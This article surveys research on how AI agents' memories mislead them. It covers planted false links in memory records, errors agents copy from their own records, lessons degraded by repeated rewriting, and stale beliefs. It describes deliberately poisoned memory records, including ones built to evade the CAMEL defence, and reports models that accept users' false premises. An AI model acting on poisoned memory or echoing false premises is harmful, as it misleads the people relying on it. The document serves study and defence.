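The researchers planted these false links in the records of four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 represent each record as a list of numbers and retrieve the records whose numbers are closest to those of the query. G-Memory and AriGraph store records as a network of connected items and follow the connections. The researchers ran each system with three language models and measured its accuracy with a clean memory. They also measured its "spurious reasoning ratio", or how often the agent followed a planted pattern. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, on the household tasks:

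| Memory system | Accuracy with clean memory | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system raised accuracy but also greatly increased reliance on the false patterns. Across all four datasets, Qwen's spurious reasoning ratios ranged from 7.3% to 21.4% without memory and from 31.8% to 88.2% with it. The accuracy gains were sometimes very small by comparison. On the long conversations, Mem0 raised Qwen's accuracy only from 27.4% to 31.9%, which is within the variation between runs, while Qwen's reliance on explicit confounding rose from 7.9% to 71.5%.

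The paper argues that better retrieval finds more useful records and more misleading ones, because the same matching process finds both. It concludes that retrieving less cannot reduce the risk without also reducing the benefit. The table is slightly more encouraging. A-Mem had the second-highest accuracy and the lowest reliance on all three types of false link, so higher accuracy does not always come with more reliance on false links.

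The researchers put the false patterns only into memory records, so the agents without memory used for comparison never saw them. The results show that agents often follow a misleading record when they have one, but not how often agents write such records themselves. That frequency would depend on the task and the system's storage rules.

The paper also describes unmeasured confounding as the hardest type in most settings, because the memory contains nothing that could reveal the hidden cause. Its data support this less consistently than the explanation suggests, though unmeasured confounding did produce the lowest ratio of the three types with every memory system for Qwen on shopping tasks and for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B on household tasks.

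Repetition may be a particular problem for systems that store a network. When two items keep appearing together, these systems can give the connection between them more weight, whatever the reason they co-occur. With Mistral on the long conversations, reliance on explicit confounding was 72.3% for G-Memory and 78.6% for AriGraph, which store networks, compared with 37.1% for A-Mem and 48.2% for Mem0. But with Qwen, Mem0 had the highest reliance of the four, so the disadvantage is not consistent.

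In another test, the researchers followed agents that had retrieved a single false record. The agents' accuracy fell over the next steps, though it sometimes partly recovered. Removing the record from one search result would leave it in the store for the next search, so the paper's proposed repair, CAMEL, works both when the system writes records and when it retrieves them.

### When agents copy their own mistakes

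The benchmark's false records were planted, so it could not show how an agent gradually fills its own memory with them. Experiments by Xiong and colleagues come closer to showing this. Their agents, which handled health records, driving routes and network attacks, wrote new records to memory as they worked, and later runs could retrieve records from earlier ones.

Xiong and colleagues call the agents' tendency to copy "experience-following". For every task, they measured how similar it was to the tasks in the retrieved records, and how similar the agent's output was to the outputs in those records. As the average task similarity rose, so did the average output similarity. This held for all three agents, and also when they replaced the small model behind the agents, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. However, these were running averages over a growing memory, and two quantities that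 both drift upward over time will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

A second experiment with the driving agent is more convincing because the researchers changed the stored records directly. They kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored routes with the correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples from the start. The gap widened as the agent worked through more tasks, both when the system stored every attempt and when a language model without the right answers decided what to store. Feedback would produce this pattern, because errors copied from memory would be stored and copied again.

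When the system stored only attempts that were close enough to the correct route, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than with the corrected examples. Selecting successes can therefore be very useful, even though it can create false links. In the time-zone example, the wrong method is in a third of the records with the rule, but would be in half of them without it. A memory with all the failures would still be better if it marked them as failures, but Xiong and colleagues' system stored every attempt as an example to follow.

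They also tested persistence without feedback by adding errors to the driving agent's initial memory and then letting it store nothing new. Its performance dropped quickly, within 500 tasks. Since the agent could not have added more errors, the initial ones were enough to cause the drop.

In the peer-reviewed version of their study (July 2026), Xiong and colleagues report that records of some seemingly correct attempts have little value as examples or are even misleading. They suggest using the results of later tasks to judge a record's quality without separate labeling. If the agent retrieves a record and then fails, that counts against the record.

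Such labels could expose the wrong method in the time-zone example. A record that skips the conversion would look fine after another easy task, but it would get a bad label as soon as the agent copied it on a hard one. The labels would not expose the cache step, because every report the sales agent produces after clearing the cache gives the record another good label.

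## What happens to good lessons when a system keeps rewriting them?

Suppose the sales agent handles the migration in week 20 well and stores a correct lesson: "Backups from before week 20 have prices in cents, so divide by 100. The live table is in dollars." A month later, the system tidies its notes and shortens this to "Check the unit and divide prices by 100 where needed." The next time it tidies them, the lesson becomes "Divide prices by 100." An agent following that lesson would also divide the live table's dollar prices by 100. The rewriting alone caused this error, since the agent made no mistake and the database didn't change again.

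### One rewrite after another

To consolidate, a system typically gives a language model its current lessons and a few new episodes and prompts it to extract whatever will help with later tasks. The model copies some lessons, merges others, adds new ones and leaves some out. The system then replaces the old lessons with the result and often discards the episodes. At the next update, the model receives only that result and the next few episodes.

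A lesson is shorter than the episodes behind it, so the model has to predict which details later tasks will need. Even if it predicts well, small losses add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had a 98% chance of preserving a given detail (an invented figure), the detail would have a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites, since $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and less than a 2% chance of surviving 200. Once the episodes are gone, the model can't recover the details it has lost.

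The preprint *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows one lesson through a series of rewrites. GPT-5.4 wrote the lesson from puzzles in which only the objects inside a frame remain. The first version explained how to find those objects and how to mirror them, which some of the puzzles required. A later version left out the mirroring but mentioned recoloring. The last version left out the recoloring too, and described moving all the objects by the same distance. The instructions about the frame survived almost word for word, but the final version covered only one of the three variations.

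### Nineteen solved puzzles

These puzzles come from ARC-AGI Stream, a test that Zhang, Lin and colleagues built. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest", with one of seven operations, such as recoloring. The researchers generate the puzzles, so they know the correct programs and which puzzles share a selection rule. If a model gets correct solutions and still writes a bad lesson, errors in the solutions can't be the cause.

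The researchers compared one-pass consolidation, in which the model sees all the solutions at once, with streaming, in which it sees them in small batches and updates its lessons after each. They used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, and gave it the correct solutions at every update. With the one-pass memory, it still solved 18 of them. After ten rounds of streaming, it solved only 10, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of failures, but the results show that this was roughly the accuracy.)

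The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. The researchers chose these puzzles because the model had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass consolidation and 55.8% with streaming. The gap of about 14 points is a better estimate of how much streaming lowers accuracy.

Another test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its ten attempts without memory. After ten rounds of consolidation, its average accuracy on them was 38.5%, compared with 58.5% without memory, and it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten attempts. A model with an even chance of solving a puzzle would fail all ten attempts only about once in 1,000 times, so bad luck can't account for 13 such puzzles.

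Other tasks showed similar declines. In the ALFWorld household simulation, streaming scored 17 to 38 points below one-pass consolidation. In the WebShop simulated store, an agent used Agent Workflow Memory, which turns past runs into reusable workflows. The agent succeeded 64% of the time when the memory drew on 8 examples but 20% of the time when it drew on 128, the same rate as with no memory.

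### Deleting and rewriting

To find out which part of an update causes the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave 400 solved puzzles to GPT-5.4, one at a time, and restricted what it could do with its lessons. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles with the same six selection rules. Without memory, it averaged 38.6%.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
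| Add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without editing them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting can damage lessons that were fine, whereas deleting a bad lesson leaves the wording of the others unchanged. In one test, allowing deletion raised accuracy from 50.0% to 64.0%. In a separate test, deleting one bad workflow from a shopping agent's memory also improved its results.

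Hiding earlier lessons helped even more, apparently because a flawed lesson influences how the model writes the next one. But it no longer helped when the model received eight puzzles per update. After 200 steps, accuracy was 56% with earlier lessons hidden and 58% with them visible. Fewer updates give errors fewer chances to spread, and seeing earlier lessons can help the model decide where new material belongs. Hiding them also isn't practical, because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see. With eight puzzles per update, it wrote almost five times as many lessons when earlier ones were hidden, and eventually ran out of context.

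The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. Forbidding rewriting while keeping earlier lessons visible raised the score by only 6.8 points, or three to four puzzles out of 50, and the default score varied by about that much between runs. Stronger evidence against rewriting comes from the version that could add and delete lessons, which scored almost 21 points higher than the default.

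The researchers attribute the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to information the model lost when it first turned a solution into a lesson. The format may also matter. The raw solutions in the table were programs. When the memory held raw solutions in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with the hidden lessons.

### How correct solutions become bad lessons

One cause of bad rewrites is grouping different kinds of problems together. After GPT-5.4 had gone through 19 puzzles ten times, its memory contained a single lesson, even though the puzzles covered all six selection rules. The lesson was to find the frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. On a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color, the model followed this lesson and failed all ten test grids, though it solved all ten without memory.

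The model could group puzzles correctly when it had more time. When it could keep raw examples, it collected examples of all six selection rules, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. A system that requires a lesson after every eight puzzles makes the model generalize long before that.

A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In one ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the initial lessons and the smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times. An early version included the point that cooling or cleaning an object is usually simpler than heating it. By the end, that distinction had disappeared, and 21 of the 38 lessons included an instruction to always light the target with a desk lamp, a step that only 8 of the 48 test tasks required. The largest model that used this memory completed 41 of the 48 tasks at the start and 22 at the end, compared with 19 without memory. In another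 run, a single update merged 50 lessons into one, and the same model's score fell from 37 to 24. A small model did the rewriting, so a stronger one might cause smaller drops.

Rewriting can also separate a lesson from its evidence. ExpeL, another memory system, counts votes for each lesson. One lesson began as specific advice about examining one object using another, and had 28 votes. After many edits, it had 99 votes and had become advice to prioritize actions that advance the current goal, which applies to almost any task. The edits hadn't reset the count, so most of those votes were for advice that the lesson no longer contained.

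Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which a lesson becomes too narrow. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles of one type, it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, one lesson was to put a mug in the cabinet as soon as it was hot, although other heating tasks end with the object on a shelf or countertop.

Showing the model its failures did not reliably prevent bad lessons. In one run, the researchers included failed attempts so the model could discard advice that hadn't worked. Instead, it treated a recurring line in the failed programs as a deliberate technique. Two of its five final lessons described an operation that none of the puzzles used.

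### A rise and a fall

Stronger models may consolidate better, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let four of them manage their own memory through OpenCode, a coding agent. The models could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes.

| Accuracy on 50 puzzles | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
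| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models peaked within the first 128 steps and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below where they started, while Claude Sonnet 5 was still up 8 points. Choosing the best of several measurements overstates the peak, and GPT-5.5 rose by only one puzzle. The declines of 5 to 11 puzzles each are harder to explain this way.

Long prompts don't seem to explain the loss in accuracy. When the researchers padded prompts with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, the word fragments a model processes, accuracy fell by less than four points. An automatic prompt optimizer recovered part of the loss from streaming, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The selected prompt instructed the model to treat its memory as a tentative hint and ignore it when it conflicted with the examples.

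### Why not keep every episode?

Keeping episodes without turning them into lessons worked very well in these tests. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of its tasks without memory, between 57.1% and 75.3% with three systems that turn episodes into lessons, and 91.1% with a summary of every stored episode in its context.

But the history keeps growing. In one of the paper's tests, 1,200 solved puzzles took up about 733,000 tokens, or roughly 600 each. At that rate, about 1,600 puzzles would fill a context of one million tokens. An agent's record of a long task can be much longer than the record of one puzzle. Retrieving only a few episodes saves space but brings back the risk that the search misses a useful one.

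Raw episodes may also transfer poorly to new kinds of tasks. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) argues for drawing lessons across many runs because these lessons can guide an agent through tasks it has never seen, and because comparing successes with failures can show where a strategy stops working. For example, the record of one sales report is most useful for making another, while the lesson "check the unit before converting prices" would also help with an unfamiliar database.

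Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept this argument and say that accumulating episodes cannot be the long-term answer. Their puzzle experiments were a weak test of whether lessons have this advantage, because the new puzzles used the same six selection rules as the stored ones, so an agent could often succeed by adapting a similar solution.

### Changing one item at a time

A system can also keep lessons without rewriting all of them at every update. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a full rewrite can lose them. The researchers tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes in full, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes.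 The researchers call this context collapse.

Their own system, ACE, stores a list of separate items. Each item contains a short piece of advice, an identifier, and counters for how often it helped or did harm. The work is divided among three roles, which the same language model can fill:

1. The Generator attempts a task and flags the items that helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector examines the attempt and extracts lessons from it.
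3. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new items.

Ordinary code then adds the new items to the list and removes near-duplicates, so the model doesn't have to write out the old advice each time.

With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector had the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it had only feedback from the environment, such as whether the code ran. On the standard set of test tasks, the model completed 63.7% alone, 67.3% with ACE but without its itemized updates, and 76.2% with the itemized updates included. Most of the gain on those tasks depended on the itemized updates. *Agentic Context Engineering* has since appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

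ACE still needs good feedback. In a test of labeling terms in financial documents, the model alone scored 70.7%. When ACE updated its list during the test, the score rose to 76.7% with the correct answers available but fell to 67.3% without them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues later tested ACE, with mixed results. On ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, ACE scored 75.3%, the best of the three lesson-writing systems but well below the 91.1% for raw episodes. On AppWorld, it scored 74% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 70% for the best version of the raw episodes, but only 52% with GPT-5.4-mini, the same as having no memory.

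ACE also declined as it kept learning. Between its peak and step 400, its AppWorld score fell 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. Itemized updates can keep one bad rewrite from erasing the whole memory, but the Reflector can still produce a wrong lesson from an attempt. The two papers used different models and training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

The best length for a memory also varies by task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only a single rule, making a long list redundant. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE as one fixed procedure among many and lets an agent revise the procedure itself. It reports contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task, and higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

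### Keeping both

Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend storing episodes as evidence and consolidating only selectively. When they let the model choose between keeping raw examples, deleting them and writing lessons, it kept many examples and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, this model generally solved more puzzles than a version that had to consolidate every time. The raw examples alone gave nearly all of the benefit, and the lessons alone gave none.

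Free choice wasn't always better, though. In another comparison, with eight puzzles per update, the model scored 39.8% with free choice and 47.8% with forced consolidation. Waiting for more evidence before updating may matter more than whether consolidation is forced. With forced consolidation, accuracy was 43.2% when the model updated its lessons after every puzzle and 59.0% when it waited for 32 puzzles.

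*Use and Disuse* (2026) proposes separate rules for the story of what happened and the knowledge extracted from it. At each consolidation, the model retells the story in less detail, but it may not shorten the extracted knowledge. It can only merge identical pieces of knowledge or revise one in light of a later statement. This rule would have protected the sales agent's lesson about old backups, if the model had followed it. It would equally protect a false lesson, because the model does not reconsider whether extracted knowledge was worth keeping.

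The sales agent could store each week's full record on disk and write new lessons every few months from those records instead of from its previous lessons. If a lesson lost its condition, the next version could restore it. The cache step would also survive, because every record begins with it.

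## How can a system tell an accident from a step that matters?

To find out whether the sales report requires clearing the cache, the agent has to skip that step in some runs and compare the results.

### Skipping the step

The agent should toss a coin before each run to decide whether to skip the cache step. If it chose the runs itself, it might skip the step only in quiet weeks, when reports are small and seldom fail, which could make the step look unnecessary when it isn't. With a coin toss, large reports, slow servers and unrecorded causes are about equally common in both groups, so a difference in failure rates comes either from the step or from chance.

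The agent could also produce the report twice from the same Monday's data, once without the step and once with it. It should skip the step in the first run, because clearing the cache then could help both runs. Slow effects are harder to test. A cache may take weeks to fill with outdated data, and an agent that clears it every other Monday will never see that happen. The agent has to leave the cache alone for as long as the problem would take to develop.

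Suppose the agent skips the step in 30 independent runs and every report is correct. If $p$ is the probability that a run without the step fails, the probability of 30 correct reports is $(1-p)^{30}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which for 30 runs gives 3/30, or 10%. The agent can conclude that skipping the step probably causes a failure in fewer than one run in ten, which may be enough for a cache.

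### A safeguard that matters once in 200 runs

Now suppose the routine also makes a backup before it overwrites last week's report, and that the agent needs this backup once in 200 runs. The probability that 30 runs without it would all go well is

$$0.995^{30} \approx 0.86$$

The backup would therefore look as useless as the cache step 86% of the time. If an agent had ten such safeguards and dropped every step that made no difference in 30 runs, it would drop eight or nine of them on average.

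| Runs without the step, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-200 problem |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |

For a weekly report, 600 runs would take more than 11 years. Even the first row holds only if later runs resemble the earlier ones. Thirty reports between January and July would not reveal a problem that occurs only at the end of the year.

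Whether to drop a step also depends on how much work a failure would lose. If the backup takes one minute and prevents a failure once in 200 runs, it is worth keeping when that failure would lose more than 200 minutes of work. After thirty clean runs, the failure rate could still be up to 10%, so those runs alone justify dropping a one-minute step only if a failure would lose less than about ten minutes of work.

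Creating the rare condition on purpose is much faster than waiting for it. In a copy of the system, the agent could interrupt a run halfway through the overwriting and then try to recover with and without the backup. One such trial can reveal more about the backup than hundreds of ordinary Monday runs. But someone has to know what the backup is for to design this test, and saved routines often don't include that information.

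A failure after the agent skips a step can also mislead, because the cause may be unrelated. If 5% of reports fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one such failure in 30 runs is about 79%, whether or not the agent clears the cache. When a task sometimes fails anyway, the system can tell whether a step helps only by comparing runs with and without it.

### Removing one workflow from a shopping agent

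Zhang, Lin and colleagues made such a comparison by removing a whole record. They had a language model turn 128 perfect demonstrations from WebShop, the simulated store, into eight workflows. Two models then attempted the same 50 shopping tasks with and without the eighth workflow.

| | GPT-5.4-mini, all eight | GPT-5.4-mini, one removed | GPT-5-mini, all eight | GPT-5-mini, one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
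| Tasks solved | 7 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Tasks that ended in a purchase | 14 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Clicks to another results page | 421 | 181 | 559 | 246 |

The eighth workflow had the agent turn pages until a suitable item appeared. It didn't define "suitable" or include a step for choosing an item, so the agent often turned pages until it gave up or ran out of steps. A filter that keeps only successful attempts couldn't have prevented this, because every demonstration had earned the full score. After two more consolidation passes through the demonstrations, the workflow was still among the 16 in memory.

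The researchers ran each condition once and did no significance test. If the tasks are independent, the larger gain, 14 percentage points, has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could explain a good part of it. The drop in page turns is much clearer and occurred with both models. GPT-5.4-mini still failed 36 of the 50 tasks without the workflow, so the workflow was far from the only problem.

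Removing records one at a time can also make a useful record look worthless. The eight workflows added in the later passes mostly repeated earlier ones for particular kinds of product. If two workflows contain the same advice, removing only one may change nothing, but removing both could do harm.

Another difficulty is the number of attempts required. Testing each of eight workflows on 50 tasks, plus 50 tasks with the full memory, takes 450 attempts. Tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to include each workflow would take fewer. After 100 tasks, each workflow would have been present about 50 times and absent about 50 times, so the same attempts would provide evidence about all eight. However, the agent would be working with about half its memory throughout, and a store with thousands of records would still need too many attempts.

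### Correcting the search instead

*The Trap of Trajectory* proposes a repair called CAMEL that needs no trial runs. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a memory system uses to compare records with a query. It doesn't change the text of the records or make extra calls to a language model.

The idea is that an embedding mixes a record's content with the situation in which the agent wrote it. A record from a kitchen task may come up in a search because both it and the query involve a kitchen, even if its advice is irrelevant. CAMEL divides the agent's work into segments during which the situation stays the same, and treats whatever the records in a segment share as context. If $h$ is a new record's embedding and $\mu$ is the average of the earlier ones in the same segment, the system stores

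$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu$$

and then adds $h$ to the average.

In an invented example, one segment has three embeddings, (5, 1), (5, 3) and (5, 5). The first number reflects the situation and the second reflects the content. The average starts at zero, so the system stores the first record unchanged, as (5, 1). It stores the second as (0, 2) and the third as (0, 3). The subtraction removes the shared 5 from the later records but not from the first. A segment can have only one record, such as "took tomato 1" before the agent walks to the fridge, so the subtraction does nothing there.

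The second part of CAMEL works during retrieval and deals with context that differs between segments:

1. It looks for directions in the embeddings along which records vary a lot from one segment to another but little within a segment. In the example, the first number is such a direction.
2. It calculates how much each retrieved record's score would change if the query moved slightly along each of these directions.
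3. It takes the median of those changes for each record and puts the records with the smallest medians first.

A record that ranked highly only because its context matched the query should move down the list. CAMEL doesn't remove the record, so a model given the whole list will still receive it.

The paper uses the median so that one dominant direction doesn't swamp the comparison, but the median can also hide such a direction. If a record's changes along five directions are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the median is 0 and the record ranks at the top, even though its score depends heavily on one direction. The paper's claim that a median of zero rules out such dependence is therefore wrong when there are three or more directions.

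Neither part can undo collider bias, which arises when a system chooses which records to store based on their outcomes. To address this, CAMEL stores any record that doesn't duplicate an existing one, whether or not the attempt succeeded. In the earlier example of orders in different time zones, the memory would include the 100 failures of the wrong method. The system would also have to mark these records as failures so that the agent doesn't copy them. In memories that store a network, CAMEL keeps a new item only if it connects to something from another session, so it could discard a useful fact because it is entirely new.

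### What CAMEL assumes and achieves

CAMEL assumes that a misleading influence stays constant within a segment and changes between segments. The cache step doesn't change between segments, because it is in every sales record. CAMEL also couldn't delete one line from a saved routine, because it only affects which records the agent finds.

It also assumes that the shared context is irrelevant, but whether a record is correct sometimes depends on that context. "Divide prices by 100" is right for backups from before week 20 and wrong for the live table. If the shared context includes the type of table, subtracting that context makes records about the two tables look more alike, so the search is more likely to return the wrong record.

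The paper tested CAMEL on its benchmark of planted false links, measuring how often the agent followed each type. These are the results for G-Memory, one of the systems that store a network, with the language model Llama 4 Maverick:

| Tasks | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 41.9% → 22.9% | 57.6% → 38.3% | 34.2% → 15.8% |
| Science experiments | 35.3% → 16.3% | 63.4% → 44.1% | 48.7% → 30.3% |
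| Long conversations | 67.8% → 46.8% | 39.5% → 20.2% | 56.3% → 37.9% |
| Shopping | 43.6% → 24.6% | 58.4% → 39.1% | 37.1% → 18.7% |

CAMEL also raised accuracy when the memory was clean, for example from 83.4% to 91.0% on the household tasks. The reported results suggest that CAMEL reduces reliance on all three types by similar amounts, but much of that reliance remains.

However, the reductions are suspiciously uniform. For unmeasured confounding, the drop is exactly 19.3 points on all four kinds of task, and it is the same on all four for AriGraph, the other system that stores a network. Across the two systems, the drop is 19.0 points in seven of eight cases for explicit confounding and 18.4 points in seven of eight for collider bias. The paper reports averages of six runs, and scores on this benchmark often varied by several points between runs. Separate experiments of this kind would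 not normally agree to a tenth of a point, so another group should reproduce the results before anyone relies on their size.

The researchers also planted false records designed to get past CAMEL. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of an agent with no memory. A-Mem, which searches by embeddings, was most vulnerable to false evidence spread thinly over many segments, while G-Memory was most vulnerable to false chains of connections that imitated real ones.

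### Asking a what-if question

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, September 2026 preprint) tests how a memory affects the model that reads it. Its method, FAME, gives the model a set of remembered examples and a what-if question that changes one thing about them. FAME then examines the model's hidden state, the numbers the model has computed just before it would answer.

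For some questions, the hidden state should stay close to where the remembered examples put it. For example, an agent that has learned to judge film reviews should use the same skill on a tweet. Other questions should move the hidden state. If "X" meant a mathematical variable in every earlier conversation, a question about social media should shift the model toward reading "X" as the platform.

FAME measures the movement by leaving out one remembered example at a time. With $N$ examples, let $M_{-i}$ be the memory without example $i$, $q_i$ that example's own question, $q'$ the what-if question, and $h$ the hidden state. The average movement is

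$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(M_{-i}+q') - h(M_{-i}+q_i)\big]$$

If the hidden state should not move, FAME compares the size of $\Delta$ with the normal spread of hidden states and flags the memory when $\Delta$ is too large. If the state should move, FAME measures how far $\Delta$ goes in the expected direction and flags the memory when that distance is too small.

Tran and colleagues report their results as AUROC. Pick one case at random in which the memory misleads the model and one in which it doesn't. AUROC is the probability that the test gives the misleading case the higher warning score. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect test gives 100%. They ran the main tests on a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters:

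| Remembered examples | What-if question | Right response | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, with a tag on every positive one | A negative review with the tag | Move | 92.2% |
| Film reviews, with a tag on every positive one | A positive review without the tag | Stay | 96.6% |
| Film reviews | A tweet | Stay | 86.9% |
| Software versions, where a higher number means older | Is the higher-numbered version newer? | Stay | 76.2% |

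(The abstract gives the highest figure as 96.7%.) Scores were lower on existing benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reasoning, from 71.6% to 86.1%. FAME beat the best alternative in each of these tests, by 2.2 to 14.6 points. Its weakest result with another model was 62.3%, on mathematics problems where Mistral-7B should have changed its approach.

A detector with an AUROC in the high eighties is not accurate enough for automatic deletion. It might catch 80% of misleading records while also flagging 20% of good ones. If 50 of 1,000 records were misleading, it would flag 40 of those and 190 good ones, so more than four-fifths of the flagged records would be good. It is therefore better to test flagged records than to delete them on the basis of the flag alone.

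The model's confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In one programming example, the model was 96.4% confident when it wrongly used an outdated function and 95.9% confident when it correctly used the one from its memory. Retrieving more examples didn't help when they all contained the same misleading pattern. In a mathematics problem, the examples all doubled a total when the question mentioned Tuesday. Given a question that required no doubling, the model answered correctly with up to eight examples but doubled the total with 12 or more.

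### Who decides what should change?

FAME needs access to hidden states, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide. It also needs suitable what-if questions. For the existing benchmarks, the researchers used 20 to 50 pairs of extra questions per problem type to work out which direction to move the hidden state.

Most importantly, someone has to specify whether the state should stay or move. When Tran and colleagues removed this information and used only the size of the movement, AUROC on the mathematics problems fell from 75.6% to 55.9% where the state should have stayed, and from 77.9% to 44.5% where it should have moved.

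The film reviews show how much this choice matters. For negative reviews with the tag, a measure that treated larger movements as more suspicious had an AUROC of 7.8%, because a large movement was the right response. Reversing the measure would give 92.2%, the same as FAME, so in that test FAME's entire advantage over measuring distance alone could come from knowing which response was right.

Someone who knows the right response could often let the model answer and check the result. FAME avoids generating and grading answers, which could matter when a system has many records to examine. But suppose the what-if question for the sales agent is how to produce the report without clearing the cache. The agent's plan should change if clearing the cache matters, and otherwise the rest of the routine should stay the same. The agent doesn't know whether the step matters, so it can't tell which result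 to expect, but it can find out by running the report without the step.

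## Do present systems notice that a belief is out of date, and act on it?

The sales agent can test the cache step in any week, but the price format changes on a particular day, and the next report will be wrong unless the agent notices. Suppose an engineer posts this message just before the migration: "From Monday, the orders table will store amounts the way our invoices print them." The invoices print amounts in dollars, such as $25.00, so the message gives the agent what it needs. But it doesn't mention cents, and nobody marks the old note as wrong.

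The agent now needs four abilities. It has to find the message among everything else in its memory and recognize that the message cancels the note "prices are in cents". If a colleague asks, "Since prices are in cents, what should I divide the total by?", it has to correct the colleague instead of answering "100". And it has to stop dividing when it produces the report, even if nobody mentions units. A system can have some of these abilities and lack others, so a single accuracy score can't show where it fails.

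### A cyclist with a broken leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that separates these abilities. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios with the help of a language model, and human experts reviewed and edited them. In each scenario, a user makes a remark that supports some belief, then later makes another that implies, without stating, that the belief is no longer true. For example, the user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The question doesn't mention cycling, but anyone who knows what a broken leg is can infer that the user won't be cycling to work that week.

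The benchmark has two kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, both remarks are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as the injury does to the belief about the commute. The researchers turned each remark into a conversation and placed both in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, alongside conversations about unrelated parts of daily life.

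They then put three kinds of question to the model, each in a separate call so that one answer couldn't help with the next:

- **Recognition:** Does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- **Action:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

These are some of the results. The last row is a memory system, LightMem, which used GPT-4o-mini to answer.

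| | Recognition: direct | Recognition: propagated | False premise: direct | False premise: propagated | Action: direct | Action: propagated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
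| LightMem | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models tested. When asked outright about a direct conflict, it almost always identified the old belief as outdated. It acted on the change less often, and when a question assumed the old belief, it usually accepted that assumption. Qwen3.5-27B identified about three-quarters of the direct conflicts but rejected the false premise in only 4% of them.

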